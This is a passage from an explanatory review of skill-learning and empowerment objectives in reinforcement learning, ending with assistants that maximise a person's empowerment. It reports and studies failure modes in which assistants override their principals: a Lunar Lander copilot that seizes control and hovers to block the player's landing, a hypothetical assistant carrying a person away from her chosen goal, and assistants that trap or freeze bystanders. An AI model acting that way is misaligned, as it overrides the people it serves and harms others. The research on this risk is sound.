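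H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

H(Z) is constant because the labels stay equally likely. The classifier's reward optimises the second term, and soft actor-critic optimises the third through its existing bonus for varied actions. Each skill therefore acts as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable, which pushes it away from the others. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, also learned how often to use each label. Eysenbach and colleagues found that it favoured skills that were already distinctive and soon practised only a few.

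Dividing by p(z) affects whether the agent is rewarded for continuing a run or for ending it. With the division, the reward is never negative as long as the classifier does at least as well as chance, so the agent gains by staying alive. Without it, the reward for four skills would lie between −2 and 0 bits, and the agent would do best to end the run immediately. Eysenbach and colleagues generally wanted the agent to survive, though they suggest leaving out the division for tasks such as Mountain Car, where the goal is to finish quickly. With the division, a skill that ends the run loses all the reward it could have earned later. The first phase may therefore not produce a skill that finishes the run, even if the external reward in the second phase favours finishing.

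### What the robots learned and how reward put it to use

Without any task reward, HalfCheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged robot learned to balance, hop and dive. In both a pendulum task and Mountain Car, the agent learned several different skills that solved the problem. *Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity* (2020) reports that policies trained only to differ from each other also learned behaviours including hopping and walking.

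These robots resemble the pendulum whose most empowered position was also its goal. According to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the standard reward for the walking robot favors survival and forward movement and penalizes effort. The first two fit the skill reward well, because a robot that stays up and travels far also reaches states that are easy to tell apart.

Eysenbach and colleagues used external reward in two ways. The simpler was fine-tuning, in which they took the skill that earned the most reward on a task and used its network as the starting point for further training. HalfCheetah, the one-legged robot and the ant all learned faster this way than from random starting weights. The graphs leave out the pretraining steps, on the assumption that only reward is hard to obtain or that the same pretraining serves many tasks. If practice were as hard to obtain as reward,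 the advantage would be smaller and might disappear.

The other way was to train a controller, a second policy whose actions are skills. It observes the state, picks a skill, runs it for a fixed number of steps and picks again. HalfCheetah's controller picked a skill every 10 steps and had to jump over hurdles. The ant's controller picked one every 100 steps and had to visit five places in order, with a reward only on reaching each one. Both learned faster than three standard alternatives, including soft actor-critic and an exploration bonus. Over a thousand steps, the ant's controller makes only ten decisions, each of which moves the ant somewhere, while an ordinary agent makes a thousand decisions about small joint movements.

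The skills also had gaps. No skill made the ant walk in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues also used the classifier to find the skill most likely to have produced an expert's movements. HalfCheetah could imitate standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but it couldn't do a handstand because no skill came close enough. For the ant's navigation task, they improved the results by letting the classifier see only the position of the ant's centre of mass. As in AntSoccer, the designer supplied knowledge about the task by choosing the sensed variables.

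### A corner that the skills cannot reach

Suppose an agent on the five-by-five grid always starts in the centre and has learned four skills, each of which takes it to the middle of a different wall and keeps it there. After the first step the classifier can always identify the skill, so each skill earns the full 2 bits per step. The charger is in the north-east corner. An agent that picks one skill for the whole run never reaches the charger, however large the reward for reaching it.

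A controller that switches between skills may do better. If each skill keeps moving in its own direction, the controller can choose north and then east, which takes the agent to the corner. Suppose the charger gives a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99. If the controller can switch every two steps, the agent arrives after four steps and gets a return of about 96, the best possible. If each choice lasts 100 steps, as it did for the ant, the agent spends most of the first 100 at the north wall, arrives after 102 steps and gets a return of about 36.

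Suppose instead that whenever the agent switches skills, the new skill first takes it back to the centre and then in a straight line to that skill's wall. The agent then never leaves a cross of nine cells, whatever the controller chooses. Because the agent never reaches the charger, its return is always zero, and the controller never learns that the charger exists.

These two sets of skills earn the same skill reward in training, although only one lets a controller reach the charger. Every training run starts in the centre and keeps one label, and in such runs the two sets behave identically (leaving aside the bonus for random actions).

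Learning more skills can help. In a simple navigation task with 25 goals spread evenly over the space, Eysenbach and colleagues found that the controller earned more reward when it had more skills to choose from. However, giving the agent more skill labels doesn't always make it learn more distinct skills.

### Why extra labels can produce duplicates

In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) asked whether the skills of an ideal learner, one that exactly maximises the mutual information between skills and states, would include the best policy for every reward.

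A policy can be described by ρ(s), the share of its discounted time that it spends in each state s. If the reward depends only on the state, the return is proportional to Σ ρ(s) r(s). Any mixture of two achievable sets of shares is also achievable, and together the achievable sets form a solid with flat faces. Because the return is a weighted sum of the shares, at least one vertex of this solid is optimal for any given reward. Every vertex is also optimal for some reward.

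The ideal learner puts all its skills at vertices, so each skill is the best policy for some task. The skills are also equally far from their average ρ̄, where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(ρ_z ‖ ρ̄) = Σ ρ_z(s) log [ ρ_z(s) / ρ̄(s) ]

Mutual information is the average of these distances over the skills. If one policy were closer to the average than the rest, the learner could raise the mutual information by never using that policy, so the skills it uses must all be equally far from the average. Unless the vertices happen to line up in a special way, at most |S| different skills can meet this condition, where |S| is the number of states. Any further labels duplicate existing skills. In one example with three states, the learner found only two skills.

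The number of vertices can be much larger, up to |A| to the power of |S| for |A| actions. For 25 cells and five actions, the limit is about 3 × 10¹⁷, compared with 25 skills. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that on many tasks, choosing the best skill will give less than the highest possible return.

The missing policies matter only to the extent that designers set tasks that need them, so the agent may not lose much. Suppose it has 25 skills, each taking a shortest path to a different cell and staying there. It could reach a charger in any of those cells. It would do worse if the reward also penalised entering a wet cell on its usual route to the charger, because it would then need a different path to the same place.

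### The best start against the worst reward

The same paper contains a more encouraging result about agents that change their behaviour instead of picking a skill. Suppose an agent starts with state shares ρ, learns the reward r and then moves to new shares ρ*. Eysenbach and colleagues define the cost of adapting as

cost(ρ, r) = min over ρ* of [ regret of ρ* + D(ρ* ‖ ρ) ]

Here regret is the average reward per step that the agent still loses compared with the best policy. The second term charges the agent for moving away from its starting behaviour. An adversary who knows ρ chooses the reward that makes the total as large as possible. The theorem states that

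min over ρ of max over r of cost(ρ, r) = max over p(z) of I(S; Z)

and that the best starting shares are the average of the skills that maximise mutual information. To start this way, the agent can draw a skill at random and follow it. There is also always a single policy with the same shares.

For example, suppose an agent makes one choice between a left room and a right room. The ideal learner has one skill for each room, so the average of the two skills is half left and half right. If the reward for the right room is R, the penalty for adapting from this average is R − ln(½ + ½eᴿ), which approaches ln 2 (about 0.69, or one bit) as R grows. If the agent instead starts by going left nine times in ten, the penalty is at most 0.11 when the reward is on the left, but can approach 2.30 when it is on the right. The even start is worse when the reward is on the left, but its worst case is better.

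The theorem holds because the worst reward requires the policy furthest from the starting policy. The best starting policy therefore minimises the distance to the furthest policy, as a town might place a fire station to minimise the longest drive. Maximising mutual information pushes the skills apart, which moves their average to this central position.

The theorem's usefulness depends mainly on its penalty for adaptation. Penalizing the distance between state shares amounts to assuming that the agent can take one exact step in the space of those shares. A real agent changes a network's weights and must explore to learn how each change affects where it goes. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation "somewhat unrealistic and idealized". They also assume finitely many states and give each skill its own parameters, whereas practical skills usually share a network.

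The adversary can choose any reward, including ones no designer would want. If the charger is usually in the north-east corner, a starting policy that favours that corner will do better on average. The theorem compares different starting policies in the same world, so it gives the agent no reason to seek out empowered places. The worst-case loss equals the largest possible mutual information, so it is higher where the agent has more control. In a locked cupboard where every skill has the same result, the loss is zero because the agent couldn't do any better.

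*The Geometry of Empowerment* gives a lower bound on the average reward of an agent that only picks among its skills, assuming random rewards that favour no state. Ji and colleagues tested how close this bound comes to the true value in small simulated worlds. It was tighter when each skill gave more control over where the agent ended up, and looser when there were more skills. The bound is therefore least informative for the large sets of skills a designer would want if the task could be almost anything.

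### Benchmarks and humanoids

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for this kind of two-phase training. Agents first practise without reward, then adapt to twelve control tasks in three domains. Eight leading methods made progress, but none solved the benchmark. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) later reported near-optimal performance for agents that saw only images.

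The later paper acknowledges that the benchmark is unusually favourable to pretraining. The environment is almost the same in both phases, so an agent can more easily learn a model of the world in the first and use it in the second. High scores may therefore reflect knowledge of how the robot's body moves more than a good set of skills. The paper suggests that more varied and adaptable behaviours could still improve the results.

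Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) tested skills more directly in *Can a MISL Fly?*, using six tasks with ten random seeds each. Their method, contrastive successor features, rewards a skill for moving steadily in its own direction, much like the score used in AntSoccer. It matched METRA, the strongest earlier method, on most tests, including covering a large area and reaching assigned goals without further training. The two methods also performed similarly with a controller on top of the skills, when a simulated humanoid had to reach a specified place and HalfCheetah had to clear hurdles, and they beat the other methods in most settings.

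METRA's designers had argued that skill learning should move away from mutual information. Zheng and colleagues disagree, showing that METRA's training is close to maximising a bound on mutual information, with an extra term that encourages exploration. But when they used the full bound as the skill reward, the ant failed to learn useful skills. They had to leave out the part that compares a label with the alternatives, the same part that held back the agents in Crafter. The best practical methods therefore don't maximise quite the same quantity as the ideal learner in the 2021 theorem.

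Zheng and colleagues said it was unclear whether their method would scale to worlds such as Craftax, which have many objects and random events. The Crafter agents described earlier have since learned skills in such a world, but they had no external reward to guide their choice among those skills.

Another practical problem is how to score a set of skills without a simulator to try them in. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024) uses a network that predicts a compressed version of the outcome from a sequence of actions. The score is high if the predicted outcomes reveal which skill the agent is using, but a penalty lowers it if the predictions don't match an encoding of the states the agent actually reaches. Without the penalty, the network could raise the score by predicting different outcomes for skills that actually lead to the same one. A high score still indicates only that the skills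 are varied, so the designer needs a reward to pick one.

### Pretraining a single policy

A designer can also skip the labels and pretrain a single policy on empowerment, as *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* does. Because a long horizon can make every state look the same, the paper adds up empowerment over many horizons, with less weight on longer ones:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …

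Here Eₙ is n-step empowerment and λ lies between 0 and 1. The results depended strongly on the length of the horizon when the agent used only one, but they hardly depended on λ, so the paper sets λ to 0.95 throughout.

The experiments took place on a grid where the agent had to reach a goal. How much pretraining helped depended on the algorithm used for the second phase:

| Algorithm | Effect of pretraining on empowerment |
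|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a simple method that adjusts only the policy | Learned faster |
| REINFORCE with a baseline to reduce random variation | Learned faster |
| Actor-critic | Learned faster, by a smaller margin |
| PPO | No clear difference |
| DQN, which learns the values of actions | Learned faster and finished slightly better |

The paper suggests that pretraining makes learning less erratic, which would help PPO less because it already has good ways of doing this. That is plausible, but the tests also differed in other ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the algorithms. The PPO and DQN agents saw images that included the goal, which changed between runs. The other agents saw only their own position and trained separately for each possible goal.

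The paper also compared two kinds of pretrained policy. One travels to cells with high empowerment. The other chooses its actions in each cell in the proportions that give it the most control from there, without seeking out high-empowerment cells. The paper describes this second policy as visiting every state equally often, and says the 2021 theorem supports using it. Both policies learned faster than an untrained agent, but the one that travels to high-empowerment cells learned fastest.

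This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the worst-case reward and an idealised form of adaptation. The experiment used REINFORCE and averaged over every possible goal. On the five-by-five grid, the cell with the highest empowerment is also the closest on average to a random goal, and something similar may explain the experiment's result.

### Picking a skill or changing one

Picking a single skill is quick when a suitable one exists. With four skills in a deterministic world, the agent can find the best one by trying each once. If the task changes, it needs four more runs, but the skills stay intact. A controller that switches between skills takes longer to train because it has to learn when to switch, but it can produce behaviour that no single skill contains. Both methods are limited to what the agent can do by using its existing skills in some order.

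Fine-tuning doesn't have this limit. The agent that stays on the cross of nine cells could learn to turn east at the north wall and walk to the charger. However, it has to find the charger before it can learn from the reward. It won't find the charger if its skill keeps it at the wall and it never makes a random move, so a designer may have to combine fine-tuning with an exploration bonus.

Fine-tuning can also destroy what the agent learned in the first phase, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* points to earlier work in which pretrained policies did poorly for this reason when the algorithm also used a critic. After pretraining, a critic estimates future empowerment or skill reward instead of the task's reward, so its first corrections can push a good policy in the wrong direction. This problem didn't appear on the paper's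 grid. With PPO, for instance, the agent did about as well whether it kept the old critic or started with a new one. Eysenbach and colleagues found in 2018 that keeping the critic sped up learning, because the best skill's reward was close to the task reward. The two rewards would differ much more on a task that rewards finishing.

Skills that share a network can also interfere with each other. Training the northward skill to turn towards the charger may change how the southward skill behaves. The designer can keep the original skills by fine-tuning a copy of the network. If the charger later moves to the south-west corner, the agent can start from the original southward skill instead of from a policy that has learned to go north and turn east.

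## Assistants that maximise a person's empowerment instead of their own

In the designs so far, the designer supplied the goal as a reward. An assistant can instead maximise a person's empowerment, which is how much her actions can influence what happens next, and she can use that influence to pursue her own goal. The assistant doesn't need to know her goal, so it can't guess wrong. But it can still keep her away from that goal if she would have more options somewhere else.

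### Opening doors for someone else

In most work on assistance, the assistant watches the person, infers her goal and helps her reach it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes empowerment as an alternative. In its illustration, a robot controls four doors and the person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer her goal concludes, wrongly, that she wants B. A robot that maximises her empowerment opens both B and C, which lead to different places. It leaves A shut because she can't fit through it, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

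Their assistant maximises the discounted sum of

R = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c × E_human(s_h)

where s_a and s_h are the states of the assistant and the person. R_original covers whatever doesn't depend on her goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much her empowerment counts. This looks like the weighted sum of reward and empowerment described earlier, but the actions inside E are now hers.

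Suppose a person on the five-by-five grid is stuck in a corner because a heavy box sits on each neighbouring cell. Her two-step empowerment is zero. An agent that maximised its own empowerment would go to the centre and leave her there. An assistant that maximises hers would remove one box, which lets her reach four cells (2 bits), and then the other, which restores the corner's usual 2.58 bits. Her empowerment still contains no information about the charger, but she knows she wants to go there and can now walk to it, wherever it is.

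### Blocks on a grid and a lunar lander

Du and colleagues tested a similar situation with a simulated person trapped by blocks. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see her goal. It estimated her empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and counting the distinct outcomes. A rival assistant kept a list of possible goals and updated their probabilities as she moved. The table shows how often she reached her goal in 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets:

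| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from all cells | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises her empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

The inferring assistant failed when it put a block on the goal by mistake. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither acted again. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would move the block, because the block takes away one of her options.

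These results support the claim that empowerment is robust to wrong guesses. They also show that this robustness can mean slower help, because inference with a short, correct list was just as reliable and took roughly half as many steps from the centre. The test favoured empowerment in one respect, since almost any extra freedom helps someone who is trapped.

In a second experiment, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's commands. Its input included the spacecraft's state and the player's last 20 commands, but not the position of the flags. Each participant played with two copilots, one trained with an empowerment bonus and one trained without it. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the first and 17% with the second (p < 0.0001). They agreed more strongly that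 the copilot trained with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They also reported having more control with it, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

Although the copilot didn't see the flags, its training reward depended on landing between them. The experiment therefore shows that empowerment can improve an assistant that also learns from the task's reward, not that it can replace that reward. Du and colleagues found real empowerment too slow to compute during play, so they used the variance of the spacecraft's final positions over ten random simulated flights. High variance can come from random scatter as well as from control, and they acknowledge assuming that the noise is similar everywhere.

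### Measuring the difference a person's action makes

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a method for larger worlds. Their assistant maximises the person's effective empowerment, summed over time:

E = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; S₊ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is her action at time t and S₊ is the state at a random later moment. Both depend on how she and the assistant actually behave.

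The method trains two networks to judge how likely a later state is. One knows her current action and the other doesn't, though both know the assistant's. The assistant's reward is the difference between their scores, which estimates

log [ p(s₊ | s, her action) / p(s₊ | s) ]

If the assistant has made her action irrelevant, both networks give the same score and it earns nothing.

With two blocks on the grid, this method did about as well as the 2020 method, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better than the 2020 method, which did worse than an assistant acting at random. Myers and colleagues also tested their method in Overcooked, a cooking game in which the assistant passes ingredients and dishes to a simulated cook. It earned average rewards of 72, 8.4 and 91 in three kitchens. An assistant that inferred the cook's reward earned 60, 6.0 and 39, and a random one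 earned 59, 6.0 and 69.

This is good evidence that the method scales better than its predecessor, but weaker evidence against inferring goals. The assistant that inferred goals did no better than random in two kitchens and much worse than random in the third, so a more capable one might have matched the new method. Every cook was also a program, and Myers and colleagues say that real people may behave differently.

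### When a person's empowerment guarantees her success

The same paper contains the original version of the theorem that Song and colleagues later adapted for language models. For a person with an assistant, it reads

√E ≤ (β/e) J

where J is now her average return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and information is in natural logarithms. The number β replaces k as the measure of consistency: she chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return she can expect after it. The earlier conditions still apply (evenly spread rewards, reachable states and a discount factor close to 1), and her choices must also take the assistant's behaviour into account.

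The proof relies on the fact that a single action has almost no direct effect on where she is in the distant future, but can still predict her future by revealing what she wants. Her actions reveal this only if some serve her goal better than others, because she would choose at random if they all led to the same return. High empowerment therefore implies that her choices affect her return.

At β = 5, an empowerment of 1 guarantees an average return of at least 0.54. At β = 20, the same empowerment guarantees only 0.14, so the bound is weaker for people who pursue their goals very consistently. Because J is an average over goals, an assistant could raise it while making things worse for the particular person it serves. Myers and colleagues note that if some goals are more likely than others, the objective needs a correction that favours the more likely states.

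### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Programmers who use AI assistants often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part based on a wrong assumption. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write only what the programmer would predictably have written and leave the decisions to her.

The training data consist of finished programs. From a random point in a program, a language model estimates how likely the next tokens are (a token is a word or part of one). The training example is the longest continuation of i tokens for which

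−log₂ p(next i tokens | text so far) < η

At η = 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability above about 80%. If the next three tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5, the example stops after the second. The language model's input doesn't include the programming problem, so its probabilities depend only on the code.

Uncertainty about the person's next token puts an upper bound on her empowerment, because the token can't carry more information about the later text than that uncertainty allows. She therefore exerts little control by typing something predictable. But an unpredictable token doesn't necessarily give her much control either. A choice between two names for a variable is hard to predict but makes no difference to what the program does, and the assistant would leave that choice to her as well.

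In one set of tests, a language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. It solved 17.6% of them with a small Llama model trained to maximise its empowerment as the assistant, compared with 7.0% with the best alternative. The paper's headline gain of 192% over a standard baseline applies to only one of six combinations of assistant and simulated programmer, and the gain in the other five was between 31% and 151%. An untrained assistant limited to ten tokens per suggestion sometimes came closer to the empowerment assistant's results. In one combination, the programmer solved 19.8% of the problems with the untrained assistant and 21.8% with the empowerment assistant, a difference within the margin of error.

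Ellis and colleagues then gave 18 people two assistants without revealing which was which. One had received the new training, while the other had not and its suggestions stopped at 20 tokens.

| Measure | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
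| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), and so were the differences in acceptance and deletion. Participants found the trained assistant less annoying. The reported results don't show whether it helped them solve more of the problem, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the stopping rule from the effect of training on code. The study set η = 4, which allows continuations with a probability as low as about 6%, so this assistant was much less cautious than the simulated one.

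### Carrying someone out of the corner she chose

Suppose the person on the five-by-five grid is sitting on the charger in the corner, where she wants to be, and the assistant is strong enough to carry her. If the assistant counts only the cells she could walk to, her empowerment is 1.12 bits higher in the centre, so the assistant carries her there and brings her back if she sets off for the corner again. The assistant has no more information about her goal than the agent in the original example had, and she now has to resist the assistant to stay on the charger.

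Du and colleagues observed this kind of failure in Lunar Lander. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A spacecraft can reach more places from the air than from the ground, so the copilot prevented the landing the player wanted. Myers and colleagues describe such conflicts as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment. They give the example of having a child, which reduces a family's choice of holidays. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason.

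The simplest protection is to limit what the assistant can do. In the grid experiments, the assistant could move blocks but not the person, and a programmer can reject any suggestion from the coding assistant. In Lunar Lander, the protection was to give empowerment a small weight (0.001), which Du and colleagues chose after testing values up to 10 with simulated players.

Effective empowerment offers some protection too, because it accounts for the assistant's own behaviour. If the assistant always returns her to the centre, her actions make almost no difference to where she ends up, so her effective empowerment is close to zero. But if the charger never moves and she always stays on it once she arrives, her next action there is completely predictable, and her effective empowerment on the charger is also zero. The assistant could raise it by repeatedly letting her arrive and then carrying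 her back to the centre, because she might vary her route on the next trip.

A more promising solution is for the assistant to take instructions. If she can name any cell and the assistant will carry her there within the horizon, she can bring about 25 outcomes, so her empowerment is log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits. This is more than she has anywhere on her own, and it is the same in the corner as in the centre, so the assistant has no reason to move her unasked. For this to work, the assistant has to count her words as actions and include its own response to them when it calculates her empowerment. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, similarly argue that an assistant guided by a suitable measure of human power would have an incentive to follow orders and accept correction.

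### Help that the person has to finish herself

An assistant that avoids taking over may also withhold help that the person wants. Du and colleagues describe someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path for her or carry her to the other end, and they say either may be appropriate. Clearing the path leaves her in control, but it wouldn't help someone who can't walk.

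A milder version of this problem appeared in the game Overcooked. The assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues present this as following the cook's lead, but a cook who wanted soup quickly might have preferred the assistant to fill the other pot. Likewise, someone who asks for a complete program doesn't want the assistant to stop at every decision.

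Supporters reply that a confident assistant with the wrong goal can do much more harm than a restrained one. Goal inference usually assumes that a person has a stable goal that her behaviour reveals, but Heitzig and Potham cite research suggesting that people's goals change and can't be identified reliably. Their working hypothesis is that an assistant can be safe and useful without any information about individual goals. Du and colleagues are more cautious. They concede that empowerment is not the best method when the assistant can infer goals accurately, and they suggest combining the two approaches. That seems right, since an assistant gains nothing by ignoring a goal the person has told it.

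### What happens to bystanders

Other people may pay for the extra control that an assistant gives its user. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this on five-by-five grids with a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to their own goals, which moved whenever they reached them. The assistant trained only for the user's benefit. The bystander's loss was

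D = J_B(random assistant) − J_B(trained assistant)

where J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over a run. A positive D means that the bystander would have had more control if the assistant had acted at random.

The table shows how often this happened over 100 random layouts for each kind of assistant:

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
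|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Maximising empowerment did less harm than pursuing the user's goal, and the difference was clear for the two more capable assistants. But even at best, it left the bystander worse off in more than a quarter of layouts. These figures measure how often bystanders lost control, not how much they lost.

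Yang and colleagues examined how the harm came about in the worst layouts. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. An assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow passage and blocked it with its own body. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there and removing the box would not have helped the user.

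Assistants pursuing the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when they could. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation assumed that the bystander moved at random, so an assistant using it already expected some interference and had less reason to prevent it. The bystander's protection comes from this crude model, and a more accurate one might remove it.

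The one remedy Yang and colleagues tested was to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used a separate set of 110 layouts, in which people had to collect a key before reaching their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment harmed the bystander in 106 of them. When the assistant maximised the sum, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also collected more reward, but the user collected significantly less. The researchers weighted both people equally and say there is no objective way to choose the weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each of them could take, which may be unrealistic.

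### Counting goals and sharing power fairly

A sum of empowerments also allows a large gain for one person to outweigh a serious loss for another. Heitzig and Potham propose an objective that limits such trades. It starts from C(g), the discounted probability that a person attains goal g, given how she and the assistant are likely to behave. Her individual power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where the sum runs over all the goals she might have. (The exponent can be any number above 1, but they suggest 2.) If she can attain either of two goals with certainty and without delay, she has one bit. If she can attain each of four goals only half the time, she has zero, because the square favours reliable control. The measure also reflects people's limitations. A control panel with a thousand settings could add almost 10 bits of ordinary empowerment, but it adds nothing to C(g) if she has no idea how to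 use it.

They then combine the power of everyone affected:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the objective favours the least powerful. Suppose ξ = 1, and a user and a bystander have 3 bits each, so P = 2. If the assistant raises the user to 5 bits and lowers the bystander to 2, the plain sum rises from 6 to 7, but P falls to 1.83. No gain for the user, however large, could make up for the bystander's loss of that one bit.

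This objective addresses the harm to bystanders more directly than it addresses the problem in the corner. Suppose each of the 25 cells is a possible goal, the discount factor is 0.9, and the person walks without help. Her power is 3.95 bits in the centre and 3.55 in the corner, so the centre still scores higher. Whether the assistant would carry her to the centre depends on the goals in the sum. C(g) counts a goal as attained as soon as she reaches it, so an assistant could let her touch the charger and then take her away. To prevent this, the designer has to include goals such as still being on the charger at the end of the day.

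Heitzig and Potham leave experiments to a companion paper. An assistant that used their objective would need no information about anyone's actual goal, but would need a model of how each person would behave when pursuing every goal on the list.
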